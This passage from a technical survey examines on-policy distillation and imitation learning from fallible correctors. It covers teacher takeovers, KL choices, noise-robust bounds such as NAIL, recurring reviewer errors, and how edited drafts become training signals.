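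With reverse KL as the loss function, a word the learner almost never writes, such as "Wait", contributes little to training, and the wrong continuation contributes most. Forward KL gives the correction more weight, but Jiang and colleagues warn that pushing a learner towards words it rarely uses can destabilise training.

### Training only on problems the learner fails

Yang and colleagues found that training only on failed problems lowered accuracy in all eight configurations they tried. Poor guidance after a wrong start could explain this, but the evidence is weaker than a result of eight out of eight suggests.

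They began with 8,000 candidate problems and kept 1,034 that a 1.7-billion-parameter learner solved at most three times in four, so "failed" problems include some the learner often got right. They trained on 904 of these, usually with a 4-billion-parameter teacher. Some configurations updated all the learner's weights, while others froze them and trained a small addition, such as a learned prefix. The learner's divergence from the teacher kept falling during training even as its accuracy in mathematics declined.

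If each configuration were equally likely to help or harm, all eight would move in the same direction with probability $2\times(1/2)^8$, or about 0.8%. This calculation treats the configurations as independent, though most shared the same 30 test problems from AIME 2024. Two of the eight did not use on-policy distillation. One imitated reference solutions, and the other learned from a reward without a teacher. For the five main configurations, the same calculation gives about 6%.

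The size of the decline is even less certain, because one problem is worth 3.3 points. Accuracy changed by 0, −6.7 and −20 points in three runs that differed only in their random seed. The original learner scored 46.7% on one evaluation and 40% on two others. When Yang and colleagues tested two of the trained models on AIME 2025, each solved one more problem than the original learner.

As a positive control, they used the same training code on ordinary GSM8K word problems, with a learner of 0.5 billion parameters and a teacher of 1.5 billion. Accuracy rose from 43.6% to 48.2% on 1,319 test problems, a gain that is very unlikely to be due to chance. This makes a fault in the code an unlikely explanation for the decline, but it can't show that the failed problems caused it, because the models and the difficulty also changed. A better control would be to train the original learner on problems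 it usually solves.

The experiment is still a good reason not to use agreement with the corrector as a measure of progress. In a separate test with rewritten prompts, the rewrites that scored higher by the teacher's likelihood tended to produce fewer correct answers (rank correlation −0.41).

### Correcting early

The simplest remedy is to train only on the early part of each output, before the learner's errors have built up. Zhou and colleagues stopped the learner after about 100 tokens. On MATH500, accuracy was higher than with training on whole outputs for all nine pairs of learner and teacher, usually by less than five points. In one pair, training on whole outputs collapsed, leaving accuracy at 5.4%, compared with 75.2% for training on the short outputs. Divergence on the later, untrained tokens also fell by 30–40%, perhaps because the opening of a solution often determines the approach.

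These nine comparisons used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. With full fine-tuning, whole outputs did better for one of two pairs, 58.2% against 56.2%. Early stopping also did less well in Wang and colleagues' experiments, where it scored below ordinary self-distillation at two model sizes and equalled it at the third.

Wang and colleagues had more success when they shortened only the failed outputs. They used the first 100 tokens of each failed output with reverse KL, and the whole of each correct output with forward KL. Average accuracy on three mathematics competitions was 2.1 to 2.7 points higher than with ordinary self-distillation, depending on model size. The gain was smaller when they shortened every output or none. On a coding benchmark, the 4-billion-parameter model's score fell from 60.3% to 54.1% with this method and to 49.2% with ordinary self-distillation.

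Zu and colleagues found that training on the first 20% of each output beat training on all of it, while training on the last 20% did worse than either. The teacher's reliability may not fully explain this, because the teacher and learner also disagreed most near the start, so the learner had the most to learn there.

Shorter outputs also save computing time, but a team can get much of that saving without ignoring late tokens. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation Need to Complete Every Rollout?*, stopped each output at a random point and gave later tokens more weight to make up for the outputs that stopped before reaching them. Accuracy was about the same as with whole outputs, and the learner generated 25–48% fewer tokens.

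The timing of a teacher's takeover also matters. *Pass the Baton* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) let a teacher step in when its most likely next word was one like "But" or "Wait" and no such word was among the learner's five most likely. On 128 problems, the learner alone scored 27.7%. Inserting only that word at each such point raised accuracy to 35.0%, and letting the teacher write three further paragraphs raised it to 42.0%. When the teacher skipped some of these points and stepped in later, accuracy fell to 34.0% and then 29.5%. Skipping points probably also reduced the number of takeovers, so the delay may not explain the whole drop.

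Even with six paragraphs per takeover, the teacher and learner together reached only 43.6%, while the teacher alone scored 60.5%. Lauffer and colleagues found little difference between early and late takeovers in coding, but they measured the trained model's success, and their expert always finished the task after taking over. A coding expert can also undo an edit or rerun a test, which gives it more ways to recover from a bad start.

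### Preparing the teacher

A team can train the teacher to handle the states where it does badly, instead of avoiding them. *Meet Students Where They Are* uses reinforcement learning to train the teacher to continue the learner's solutions from random points, rewarding it when it reaches the right answer. It then fixes the teacher's weights and runs ordinary on-policy distillation.

After this practice, Qwen3-4B solved 47.7% of problems when it inherited 90% of the learner's solution, up from 22.4%. Both tests used the same partial solutions, so the teacher had originally failed on many that could be rescued. Its accuracy when working alone fell from 61.0% to 54.4%, but it became a better teacher. The learner it trained reached 35.3%, compared with 31.5% under the original teacher. With an equal amount of reinforcement learning on whole problems instead, the learner reached only 32.0%. For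 the DeepSeek pair, the advantage over that control was 0.9 points, which is too small to trust from a single run.

In *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by having a teacher briefly take over during the learner's training. Over three runs, learners averaged 47.4% with a teacher that had practised on learner-written beginnings and 45.2% with one that had practised on whole problems. The first teacher also helped a smaller learner whose work it had never seen. This is encouraging for teams that can't prepare a new teacher for every model, although both learners came from the same model family.

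### Rewriting the whole attempt

Jiang and colleagues address this by having the teacher read the learner's complete attempt and write an improved version. The learner then trains on that version, so the labels follow the corrected solution and can show how a correction continues. A 4-billion-parameter learner trained this way with a separate 8-billion-parameter teacher averaged 2.1 points higher on five mathematics benchmarks than with ordinary on-policy distillation. Writing a second solution takes extra time, but the rewritten solutions were often shorter, which made the training itself faster.

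Ma and colleagues obtained the opposite result with the same method. Their 1.7-billion-parameter learner reached 29.0% with rewriting and 39.4% with ordinary distillation. The two studies used different teachers, and Ma and colleagues turned off the learner's long reasoning before each answer, while Jiang and colleagues left it on for their learner of that size. Xu and colleagues also report that rewritten solutions often contain visible traces of the repair. Rewriting is the remedy closest to a human edit of a finished draft, but the evidence for it is mixed.

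### Showing the corrector the answer

A corrector who has a reference solution should be harder to mislead. Wang and colleagues' teacher could still be misled despite having reference solutions, but self-distillation with those solutions improved their models on average.

Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* that on-policy self-distillation can also harm models that reason at length. The harm grew with the amount of information that the teacher had and the learner lacked. A teacher with the extra information penalised the words with which the learner began to reconsider, while a teacher without it supported them. A plausible reason is that a teacher that knows the answer doesn't need to stop and check, so training teaches the learner to skip checks it does need.

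Imitating reference solutions directly is no safer. In Yang and colleagues' study, showing the learner a worked solution, before any training, raised its accuracy by 27 points on the problems it didn't always solve. But when they trained it to imitate such solutions, its AIME accuracy fell by 11.7 points in the one run they tried.

### What human reviewers might do differently

Every corrector in these experiments was a model, so any advice for human reviewers is an inference. People may be harder to mislead because they can reject an attempt outright, whereas the model correctors had to build on the learner's text. But a 50-step coding history is long and tiring to read, which may make people more likely to miss mistakes.

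The best-supported suggestion is to correct the first error, using rollback where possible, and give later ones less attention. The 100-token cutoff should not carry over to coding agents, whose first mistake can come at any point. Reviewers could also read the task and sketch their own approach before they open the agent's attempt, so they have something to compare it with.

Reviewers also need to be able to abandon an attempt. If the interface only accepts a next step, a reviewer facing a hopeless plan has to supply the least bad continuation, and the agent then trains on it as if it were good advice. A restart option should require the reviewer to choose which step to return to, because a solution written from the beginning doesn't show where the attempt went wrong.

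Reference material, such as a known fix or a set of tests, will probably help reviewers notice errors, but it may also lead them to judge the agent using information it didn't have. A reviewer who has seen the fix might mark every exploratory file search as wasted effort, and the agent could learn to stop searching. It seems safer for reviewers to base each correction on the information the agent had, and to use the reference only to check it.

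A team can test whether its own reviewers have this problem by running prefix completion with them. It would randomly assign each task to be either started from scratch or taken over half-finished from the agent, then compare how often reviewers succeed. Detecting a fall in the success rate from 80% to 65% would take about 135 tasks in each group. No reviewer should see the same task twice, and reviewers should have the same tools and time limits in both groups.

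## What wrong corrections do to the trained model

The harm from a wrong correction depends on whether the same error recurs in similar states and on whether the learner or the corrector was acting when it happened. The average error rate doesn't measure either factor. None of the experiments below used human correctors, and in most of them the experimenters deliberately corrupted the corrections.

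### Matching the corrector, errors included

Log loss rewards the learner for matching what the corrector actually does. If $q(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the corrector gives answer $a$ in state $s$, the expected loss in that state is

$$-\sum_a q(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s)=\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)+\text{constant}$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence term is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The constant reflects the corrector's unpredictability, which training cannot remove. To reach the lowest loss, the learner must therefore make the corrector's errors as often as the corrector does.

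Suppose reviewers label every step of the coding agent's attempts, and 10% of the labels are random slips. If a learner matches the reviewers perfectly and samples its actions, the probability that it gets through 50 steps without copying a slip is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. Its success rate would be higher, because some slips are harmless and the agent can undo others.

The agent can avoid these slips by always taking its most likely action (greedy decoding). If the right action has a probability of 90% in every state, a greedy agent never slips. *Transcendence* (2024) proves a version of this for an expert who answers at random a fixed share of the time and correctly otherwise. A learner that matches this expert will outperform it once the sampling temperature is low enough, because lowering the temperature shifts probability towards the most likely answers. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*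 (2025) notes that with several experts, this works as long as their errors are uncorrelated.

A real model has to estimate the most likely action from limited data. A long coding history almost never recurs exactly, so the model pools labels from similar states. Slips cancel out only if the model can't predict them. For example, if reviewers nearly always mistype one confusing file name, the model can learn the typo.

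### Why slips do more damage in demonstrations

A wrong label doesn't affect the next state, because the agent carries out its own action instead of the labeled one. When a person makes a mistake in a demonstration, the mistaken action is carried out, so it affects every later state.

Sriraman and colleagues measured this difference in their noisy-expert model, where the corrector follows the clean expert with probability $1-\eta$ and otherwise draws from a noise distribution $\nu$. They first assume that the learner knows both $\eta$ and $\nu$. It can then search for the policy that best explains the corrector's answers once the same noise is added to it. Let $D$ be the squared Hellinger distance between the complete rollouts of this policy and those of the clean expert, on a scale from 0 to 1. Up to constant factors, learning from demonstrations gives

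$$D\lesssim\frac{1+\eta\kappa}{(1-\eta)^{H+2}}\,D_{\text{demo}}$$

and learning from relabelled states gives

$$D\lesssim\frac{1+\eta\kappa}{(1-\eta)^{2}}\,D_{\text{label}}$$

$D_{\text{demo}}$ compares the corrector's complete rollouts with those of the learner plus noise. $D_{\text{label}}$ compares their answers in states the learner reached without noise. $\kappa$ measures how well the noise can disguise the clean expert's behaviour, and equals 1 when the policies are deterministic. The table shows the remaining factors for H = 50.

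| Noise rate | Factor for demonstrations | Factor for relabelled states |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.7 | 1.02 |
| 5% | 14 | 1.11 |
| 10% | 240 | 1.23 |
| 20% | 110,000 | 1.56 |

These factors convert the distance measured in training into a guaranteed distance from the clean expert, and are not error rates. If training reduces the measured distance to 0.0001, then at 10% noise the guaranteed distance is about 0.024 for demonstrations and 0.00012 for relabelled states, ignoring constants. The factor of 240 for demonstrations means that a team needs roughly 240 times as many of them to get the same guarantee as with a perfect expert. Foster and colleagues found no such growth with the horizon when the expert is perfect.

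The factor for demonstrations becomes large once the noise rate is well above $1/H$, which is 2% for the coding agent. A team whose reviewers make mistakes in 1% of steps can mostly ignore this factor. The threshold is far lower if each token counts as a step.

Sriraman and colleagues prove that the exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case, using a corridor-like task in which one action leads to the next step and any other leads to a dead end. Two candidate policies agree until the last step, where they always differ. Noise before that step always leads to a dead end, so at 10% noise and 50 steps, only about 1 demonstration in 175 reaches the last step. A learner that acts for itself reaches it every time and can receive a correction there.

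If every mistake ruined a demonstration, only 0.5% of demonstrations would pass, and the team would have to collect about 194 for each one it kept. In real demonstrations, mistakes usually do less damage than this, because reviewers repair some of them and tests can reject failed attempts.

A takeover lies between the two cases, because the corrector's slips affect only the states after the handover. If we replace H in the formula with the length of the takeover, the factor at 10% noise is 1.7 for a takeover of three steps and 17 for one of 25 steps. This is an extrapolation, since Sriraman and colleagues don't analyse takeovers, but it is another reason to keep takeovers short when nothing checks the outcome.

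The theory also suggests that relabelling can tolerate less accurate correctors. Suppose correctors labelled without feedback, as the students in Laskey and colleagues' study did, and this tripled the coding agent's noise rate to 30%. Even then, the factor would only be about 2. This holds for errors that behave like the model's noise, not for errors that recur.

### When noise looks like a deliberate choice

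The value of $\kappa$ matters when the clean expert sometimes varies its actions on purpose. Sriraman and colleagues call their condition *domination*. It compares the noise with two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, and requires that

$$\nu(a\mid s)\le\kappa\,\big(\pi(a\mid s)+\pi'(a\mid s)\big)$$

for every action that either policy might take. Suppose that in some state, both the clean expert and the learner ask the user a question 1% of the time, while half of all noisy answers are also questions. Then $\kappa$ must be at least 25, and at 10% noise the term $1+\eta\kappa$ is 3.5. Seeing a question reveals little about the clean expert, because most questions are noise.

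Without any limit on $\kappa$, the guarantee for relabelled states weakens to

$$D\lesssim\frac{\sqrt{H}}{1-\eta}\sqrt{D_{\text{label}}}$$

A measured distance of 0.0001 then guarantees only about 0.08 for the coding agent. Sriraman and colleagues show that the dependence on $\sqrt{H}$ is necessary in this case. This dependence is still much milder than the exponential growth for demonstrations.

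### The NAIL algorithm

These bounds are useful only if the learner can make $D_{\text{label}}$ small. Sriraman and colleagues' algorithm for this is NAIL, short for Noise-robust Aggregation for Imitation Learning. It starts with a finite list of candidate policies and gives them all equal weight. Each round has three steps:

1. The weighted mixture of policies acts for a whole rollout.
2. The noisy corrector labels every state in it.
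3. NAIL multiplies each policy's weight by the probability that the policy, with noise added, would have given those labels. It first raises this probability to the power $1/H$, so that one long rollout doesn't change the weights too abruptly.

At the end, it returns the mixture from a randomly chosen round. Unlike DAgger, NAIL never lets the corrector share control. The number of rounds needed to bring $D$ down to $\varepsilon$ is at most of the order of

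$$\frac{H^2\log|\Pi|}{\varepsilon^2(1-\eta)^2}$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies. Doubling the task from 50 to 100 steps therefore multiplies this number by four, whereas it multiplies the factor for demonstrations by 194. In the worst case, any interactive method needs a number of rounds that grows at least in proportion to H, so there may be room for improvement.

A language model can represent too many policies to list, so for their experiments Sriraman and colleagues kept the main idea but replaced the weights on policies with ordinary gradient descent. The learner generates its output greedily, and training moves its token probabilities towards the corrector's at each position. Standard on-policy distillation samples the learner's output instead, which adds the learner's random mistakes to the states given to the corrector.

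### When nobody knows the noise

A team rarely knows how often its reviewers slip or which wrong answers they give, and more data can't reveal this without some further assumption. Suppose that in one kind of state, reviewers run the full set of tests 80% of the time and a single test 20% of the time. The clean expert may always run the full set, in which case the single tests are slips, or may deliberately run a single test 20% of the time. Both explanations produce the same distribution of labels, so no learning method can distinguish them from the labels alone.

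Sriraman and colleagues get around this by assuming that the clean expert is deterministic. They also require the right action to keep its lead over every wrong one. With $\rho$ again as the largest share of the noise on a single wrong action, this is certain if

$$\eta(1+\rho)<1$$

The learner needs only upper limits on $\eta$ and $\rho$ that meet the condition, not their exact values. The number of rounds is then at most of the order of

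$$\frac{\log|\Pi|}{\varepsilon\,(1-\eta(1+\rho))^2}$$

with the upper limits in place of $\eta$ and $\rho$. The horizon has disappeared. With 10% noise, the last factor is 1.3 if the slips fall evenly on ten wrong actions and 1.6 if they all fall on the same one. With 45% noise on a single wrong action, it is 100, and at 50% the guarantee fails.

The method behind this result, NAILGUN, acts greedily and increases a candidate policy's weight each time the policy agrees with a label. With 10% noise spread evenly over ten wrong actions, the label matches the clean expert at least 90% of the time when a candidate disagrees with that expert, and it matches the candidate at most 1% of the time. On average, each such disagreement reduces the candidate's weight relative to the clean expert's to at most 28% of its previous value.

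The assumption of a deterministic expert fits arithmetic better than programming. Suppose a good programmer chooses among 15 equally good commands, each making up 6% of the labels, and one recurring mistake makes up the other 10%. The mistake is then the most common label, so a greedy learner would always choose it. A team could reduce this problem by treating equivalent commands as the same action when comparing labels.

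### The same error rate with different results

Suppose reviewers in one group have a 10% chance of making an accidental mistake in any state. Reviewers in a second group share the false belief about the log files, so they are always wrong in one kind of state, which makes up 10% of all states, and right in the rest. Both groups have the same overall error rate, but they need opposite remedies.

More labels solve the first group's problem. With five independent labels for the same state, wrong answers form a majority less than 1% of the time, even if every slip is identical. For the second group, all the labels already give the same wrong answer, so adding more only makes the model more confident in it. The noise rate in those states is 100%, so the condition $\eta(1+\rho)<1$ fails there even though the average noise rate of 10% seems safe.

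The second group's errors may affect fewer tasks, though. If the affected states are scattered at random, almost every 50-step task contains at least one, but if they occur only when a task involves timestamps, they are confined to a tenth of tasks.

Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, tested a recurring error on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using the GSM8K word problems. They chose questions that mention percentages, ratios or fractions, and added a step to each reference solution that multiplied the correct answer by 1.25. The altered solutions made up 40% of the training examples, and the rest were correct. The table shows accuracy on held-out questions.

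| Training steps with the false rule | Training loss | Affected questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.237 | 67% | 77% |
| 1,000 | 0.055 | 11% | 75% |
| 3,000 | 0.011 | 6% | 68% |
| 8,000 | 0.007 | 6% | 70% |

The training loss fell throughout, so it did not reveal the damage. Overall accuracy would also have understated it, because the affected questions made up only 16% of the test. The false rule was unusually easy to learn because the training solutions stated it and applied it every time. A reviewer's mistaken belief may be harder for a model to infer.

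Zhang and colleagues also give a simple mathematical reason why longer training can't help. Suppose the true loss $L$ is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, and bad labels add a constant error $b$ to every gradient. With learning rate $\gamma$, the parameters $\theta$ change by

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\gamma\big(\nabla L(\theta_t)+b\big)$$

When wrong corrections err in a consistent direction, they add a bias $b$ to the gradient of $L$, the loss on correct corrections. Training then settles where $\nabla L(\theta)=-b$ instead of at the correct solution, where $\nabla L(\theta)=0$, and extra steps bring the model closer to the wrong point. Random mistakes also disturb the gradient, but their effects vary from one example to the next and partly cancel.

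### How the theory did with artificial noise

Sriraman and colleagues tested their theory on two tasks. In the first, a very small model added 31 numbers, keeping only the remainder after division by 7, and wrote down the running total at each step. The corrector replaced a total with a random digit 20% of the time. After its first wrong total, it wrote random digits for all remaining steps. About 0.3% of its demonstrations were error-free.

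Behaviour cloning learned nothing from this corrector, and neither did two versions of standard on-policy distillation, even after more than a million interactions. Both versions based on NAIL reached perfect accuracy. With a corrector that made no errors, behaviour cloning learned fastest, as Foster and colleagues' theory predicts.

The experiment's design strongly favoured greedy outputs because the corrector also gave random answers after any mistake by the learner. One version of standard distillation failed even when the corrector made no errors of its own, because the learner's sampling mistakes made the later labels useless. The experiment therefore shows the value of preventing the learner's mistakes as well as the learner's robustness to noise. In some milder settings, a little noise helped behaviour cloning, possibly because it added states that perfect demonstrations never include.

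The second task used GSM8K. The teacher was a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters, and the learner had 270 million. At a sampling temperature of 1, the teacher solved 60% of the test problems. At a temperature of 4, it often produced random characters and solved none. Behaviour cloning on this output reduced the learner's accuracy from 9% to zero. With the same teacher at the same temperature, the version of NAIL that uses reverse KL raised the learner's accuracy above 9%.

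This is not very surprising, because raising the temperature from 1 to 4 makes the teacher's probabilities more similar but doesn't change their order. The most likely token stays the same, and reverse KL training uses the teacher's probabilities directly. This teacher differs from a person with a false belief, who doesn't rank the right answer first.

Both kinds of noise differ greatly from human error. People usually make plausible mistakes instead of typing random characters, and their errors cluster around particular topics and drafts. The assumption that a corrector becomes useless after one mistake is also too pessimistic, because people can often recover. The experiments support the theory's explanation of random slips, but they don't show that NAIL would learn well from fallible reviewers.

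### Which errors pass from teacher to learner

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrOPD*, trained a more realistic error into their teachers. They fine-tuned teachers from four model families to score a list of eight items but stop after the seventh about 20% of the time. Before training, the learners made this mistake in at most 1 of 808 samples. Each learner trained on its own outputs with either forward or reverse KL, for 42 steps of 128 prompts.

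Training with forward KL raised the learners' error rates by 13 to 23 percentage points, close to the teachers' own rates, and plain fine-tuning on the teachers' outputs raised them by 19 to 23 points. Reverse KL raised them by less than 0.05 points. Human corrections normally arrive as text without probabilities, and training on that text works much like forward KL, so the model will probably pick up reviewers' errors at roughly their original rate.

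Reverse KL differs because the size of its update depends on how often the learner already makes the error. Let $p$ be the learner's probability of the error and $q$ the teacher's. In a simplified case with two possible actions, the log-odds of the error rise at a rate proportional to

$$p(1-p)\left(\log\frac{q}{1-q}-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

under reverse KL, and to $q-p$ under forward KL. If the teacher errs 20% of the time and the learner 0.07%, forward KL starts out about 50 times faster. Li and colleagues tested this explanation by enlarging the reverse KL update at the seventh item to the size of the forward KL update, leaving its direction unchanged. The learner then picked up the error in every run, for both pairs of models they tried.

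Reverse KL delays these errors but doesn't block them. When Li and colleagues trained one learner for 210 steps, three of eight runs acquired the error. Learners that already made the error, even in only 0.1% to 0.3% of samples, learned it within 42 steps. The error could also spread through a related, more common decision. One learner often ran past the end of the list but never stopped early. Training corrected the overruns but raised early stops from zero to 9% of samples. A teacher without the planted error corrected the overruns without causing early stops.

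The delay might also affect useful corrections, such as a "Wait" that the learner rarely writes. Li and colleagues tested only errors, so their results don't show whether rare improvements spread just as slowly.

Greedy decoding can hide an inherited error. As the argument about the most likely action implies, Qwen3 learners produced almost perfect lists with greedy decoding, while their sampled outputs contained the error about as often as the teacher's. This helps a team that deploys the model with greedy decoding, but a team that tests with greedy decoding and deploys with sampling would miss the error. Greedy outputs from the Llama and Olmo 3 learners did get worse under forward KL, so an average error rate of 20% doesn't guarantee that the right action stays the most likely one for every prompt.

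Some teachers are useful even when their final answers are wrong. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) considered a learner with two possible teachers, and compared on-policy distillation on problems that both teachers solved with distillation on problems that neither solved. The gains were similar, but slightly larger from the unsolved problems. *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (2026) found that learners improved about as fast when they trained only on outputs where some of the teacher's token signals were noisy.

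These results are consistent with the planted-error experiments, because one bad step can make a solution end in the wrong answer even when hundreds of the teacher's other labels are sound. A corrector's error rate on final answers is therefore a poor measure of the quality of its labels. The second paper also questions whether learners in such cases improve by matching the teacher at all, so the results may be weak evidence about training on human text.

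### When the errors depend on the learner

The noisy-expert model does not account for errors that the corrector copies from the learner. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that the share of a teacher model's continuations ending in the learner's wrong answer rose from 1% to 35% as the teacher continued from longer pieces of incorrect solutions.

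A simple calculation shows how such errors can persist. Suppose a model makes a particular error in a share $p$ of its outputs. Reviewers miss a share $m$ of these errors and introduce the same error into a share $d$ of the correct outputs. If the next model matches the edited outputs exactly, its error rate is

$$p'=mp+d(1-p)$$

Repeated rounds bring the error rate to $d/(1-m+d)$, where $m$ is the share of errors reviewers miss and $d$ is the share of correct outputs into which they introduce the error. Beck and colleagues' crowdworkers missed 69% of the breaches of a subtle rule. If reviewers did the same and also introduced the error into 2% of correct outputs, the rate would settle at about 6%. Reviewers would then be changing fewer than 4% of outputs, and half of those changes would be harmful. A team that used the low editing rate to measure quality would overestimate the model. If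 reviewers never noticed the error and sometimes introduced it, the rate would climb to 100%.

Zhang and colleagues tested a feedback loop of this kind on the GSM8K questions. They first trained the model on the false rule for 200 steps, which reduced accuracy on the affected questions from 67% to 31%. Every 500 steps after that, the model answered the training questions again. For a random fifth of them, a program chose the next training answer according to whether the model's answer was closer to the true or the false one. If the model's answer was close to neither, the program kept the previous training answer.

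Accuracy on the affected questions fell to 13% by step 1,700, while the training loss kept falling. The loop began with false answers for all the affected questions and may have preserved them mainly because the model had already learned them. It might have preserved correct answers if the model had started with those. The experiment doesn't show that feedback is worse than a fixed error, since the fixed rule reduced accuracy to 11% within 1,000 steps.

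Zhang and colleagues trained an image classifier on ten kinds of object and changed the label of each car picture with a probability of 50%. When they chose the new labels at random, the classifier still recognised 92% to 94% of cars in clean test images. When they instead used the wrong class that the classifier currently ranked highest, average accuracy fell to between 23% and 50%, with large differences between runs.

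Sriraman and colleagues' condition helps explain this result. If random changes are spread evenly over the nine other classes, the right label appears 50% of the time and each wrong one about 6%. If all the changes to a picture go to one class, the right and wrong labels are tied at 50%. So the harm could come from concentrating the errors on one answer as well as from the feedback loop. A useful control would have given each picture the same wrong label every time its label was changed.

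Once a model has learned a recurring error, examples aimed at that error correct it much better than additional ordinary data. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues added a small mark to the training pictures of cars, and the classifier began to rely on it. Adding the mark to other test pictures changed 34% of the predictions. After the researchers continued training with 50 extra examples, about half of which showed other objects with the mark and their correct labels, that share fell to 10%. Training with the same pictures without the mark reduced it only to about 25%.

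When Zhang and colleagues simulated a search for the best region of a landscape, ten randomly placed observations corrected a false ranking in none of 19 runs, while five observations from the neglected region corrected it in all 19. For the reviewer with the log files, the equivalent would be a few examples whose timestamps someone had checked against the server. But Zhang and colleagues knew in advance which belief was wrong, and a team usually has to find that out first.

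## Turning human edits into training data

A team can pay reviewers to label an agent's steps, but most corrections a deployed product collects by itself are edited drafts and follow-up messages. To turn these into training labels, the team has to decide which part of each correction to treat as the right answer, and this decision affects which of the user's errors the model learns.

### Three signals in one edit

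Suppose a model drafts this email: "The review is on Tuesday 4 March. I have attached the agenda." The user changes the date to Thursday 6 March and sends the email without noticing that it has no attachment. Misra and colleagues point out that an edit like this contains three training signals, which researchers usually study separately.

The simplest approach is to treat the edited text as a target. With $x_i$ as the request and $y_i'$ as the edited draft, fine-tuning on $n$ edits maximises

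$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\pi(y_i'\mid x_i)$$

The model trains on all twelve words of the email, including the ten the user didn't change, so it learns the right date but also learns to promise an attachment.

The team can instead treat the edited text as preferred to the draft. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method for training on such comparisons, maximises the average of

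$$\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $y$ is the draft, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model that wrote it, $\beta$ is a positive constant, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The sentence about the attachment appears in both versions, so its effects largely cancel, and training mostly moves probability from the old date to the new one. Drafts that users didn't change have no effect on DPO training, because the two terms are then equal. Fine-tuning would treat every such draft as a correct answer, even if nobody had read it.

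The size of the edit can also serve as a penalty in training. Misra and colleagues count the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the draft into the final text, then divide by the length of the draft. For the email, counting in words, the penalty is 2/12, or about 0.17. A team could train a second model to predict this penalty for any draft, then use reinforcement learning to make the first model write drafts that need little editing. But the measure is crude, because changing "the agenda" to "our programme" would add the same penalty as correcting the date.

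### How repeated editing could improve a model

Misra and colleagues analyse all three signals using one model of the user. The goal is a policy that writes drafts users rarely change while staying fairly close to the original model:

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{-c(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $c(x,y)$ is the average cost of the edits that users make to draft $y$. They assume that the user's edits, which follow the distribution $q$, satisfy a *balance equation*:

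$$\frac{q(y'\mid x,y)}{q(y\mid x,y')}=\frac{\pi_\beta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_\beta(y\mid x)}$$

The analysis assumes that the more probable $y'$ is than $y$ under the target policy, the more often the user changes $y$ into $y'$ rather than the reverse. It also assumes that the user turns any draft into the best response with probability at least $\gamma$.

The balance equation is a strong idealisation. It requires that a user who sometimes changes one plausible draft into another also sometimes makes the opposite change. But a person who corrects "Tuesday" to "Thursday" would rarely change "Thursday" to "Tuesday".

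Under these assumptions, editing always brings a model's output closer to the target. Let $q\circ\pi$ be the distribution of final texts when policy $\pi$ writes the drafts and the user edits them. Misra and colleagues' *contraction lemma* is

$$\lVert q\circ\pi-\pi_\beta\rVert\le(1-\gamma)\,\lVert\pi-\pi_\beta\rVert$$

where the distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of responses. The proof has two parts. First, summing the balance equation over all drafts shows that editing leaves the target distribution as it was. Second, at least a share $\gamma$ of edits ends at the same best response whatever the draft said, so only the remaining $1-\gamma$ can preserve a difference between the model and the target.

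For example, suppose a user editing a draft reaches the best response with probability 0.3. In each idealised round, the user edits the current model's drafts, and the retrained model reproduces the edited texts exactly. Each round then leaves at most 70% of the distance to the target, so after five rounds at most $0.7^5$, or about 17%, remains.

Retraining is never exact in practice. If each round adds an error of up to $e$, then by the same argument the distance eventually settles at no more than $e/\gamma$, which is 0.10 for $e=0.03$ and $\gamma=0.3$. The value of $\gamma$ also has to hold for the drafts that are hardest to correct. Beck and colleagues' crowdworkers flagged only 31% of the subtle rule violations, so $\gamma$ could hardly be higher than 0.31 for a draft that contains one.

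The argument fails when errors are systematic. The reviewer with the log files, for example, deletes every correct timestamp conversion. If the best response is what the clean expert would write, this reviewer never produces it, so $\gamma$ is zero and the lemma doesn't guarantee any progress. The balance equation also fails, because the reviewer changes right answers into wrong ones and never the reverse.

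If the best response is instead the one that needs the least editing, the assumptions could still hold, but each round of training would bring the model closer to the reviewer's mistake. A fault that no reviewer notices has a similar effect, since drafts that contain it need no extra editing.

### What more edits can fix

The three signals have different limits even when the assumptions hold. For each signal, Misra and colleagues derive an upper bound on the number of edits needed to bring a model's excess cost down to $\varepsilon$. Each bound grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving $\varepsilon$ roughly quadruples the bound.

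| Signal | What increases the number of edits needed | What remains with unlimited edits |
|---|---|---|
| Edited text as a target | A larger class of possible policies | An error that depends on $1-\gamma$ and on how far the original model was from the target |
| Edited text preferred to the draft | The same, plus comparisons that cover too few of the relevant responses | Nothing |
| Size of the edit as a cost | The same, plus drafts that rarely resemble good responses, or a complicated cost function | Nothing |

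Fine-tuning has a permanent error because it converges to $q\circ\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the user's edits of the original model's drafts. Collecting more of those edits still completes only one round of the process in the lemma. With $\gamma=0.3$, up to 70% of the distance could remain after that round. To reduce it further, the team has to collect edits of the new model's drafts.

Preference training avoids this limit because the balance equation implies a simple rule for comparisons. The probability that the edited text in a pair is $y'$ rather than $y$ is

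$$\sigma\left(\frac{c(x,y)-c(x,y')}{\beta}\right)$$

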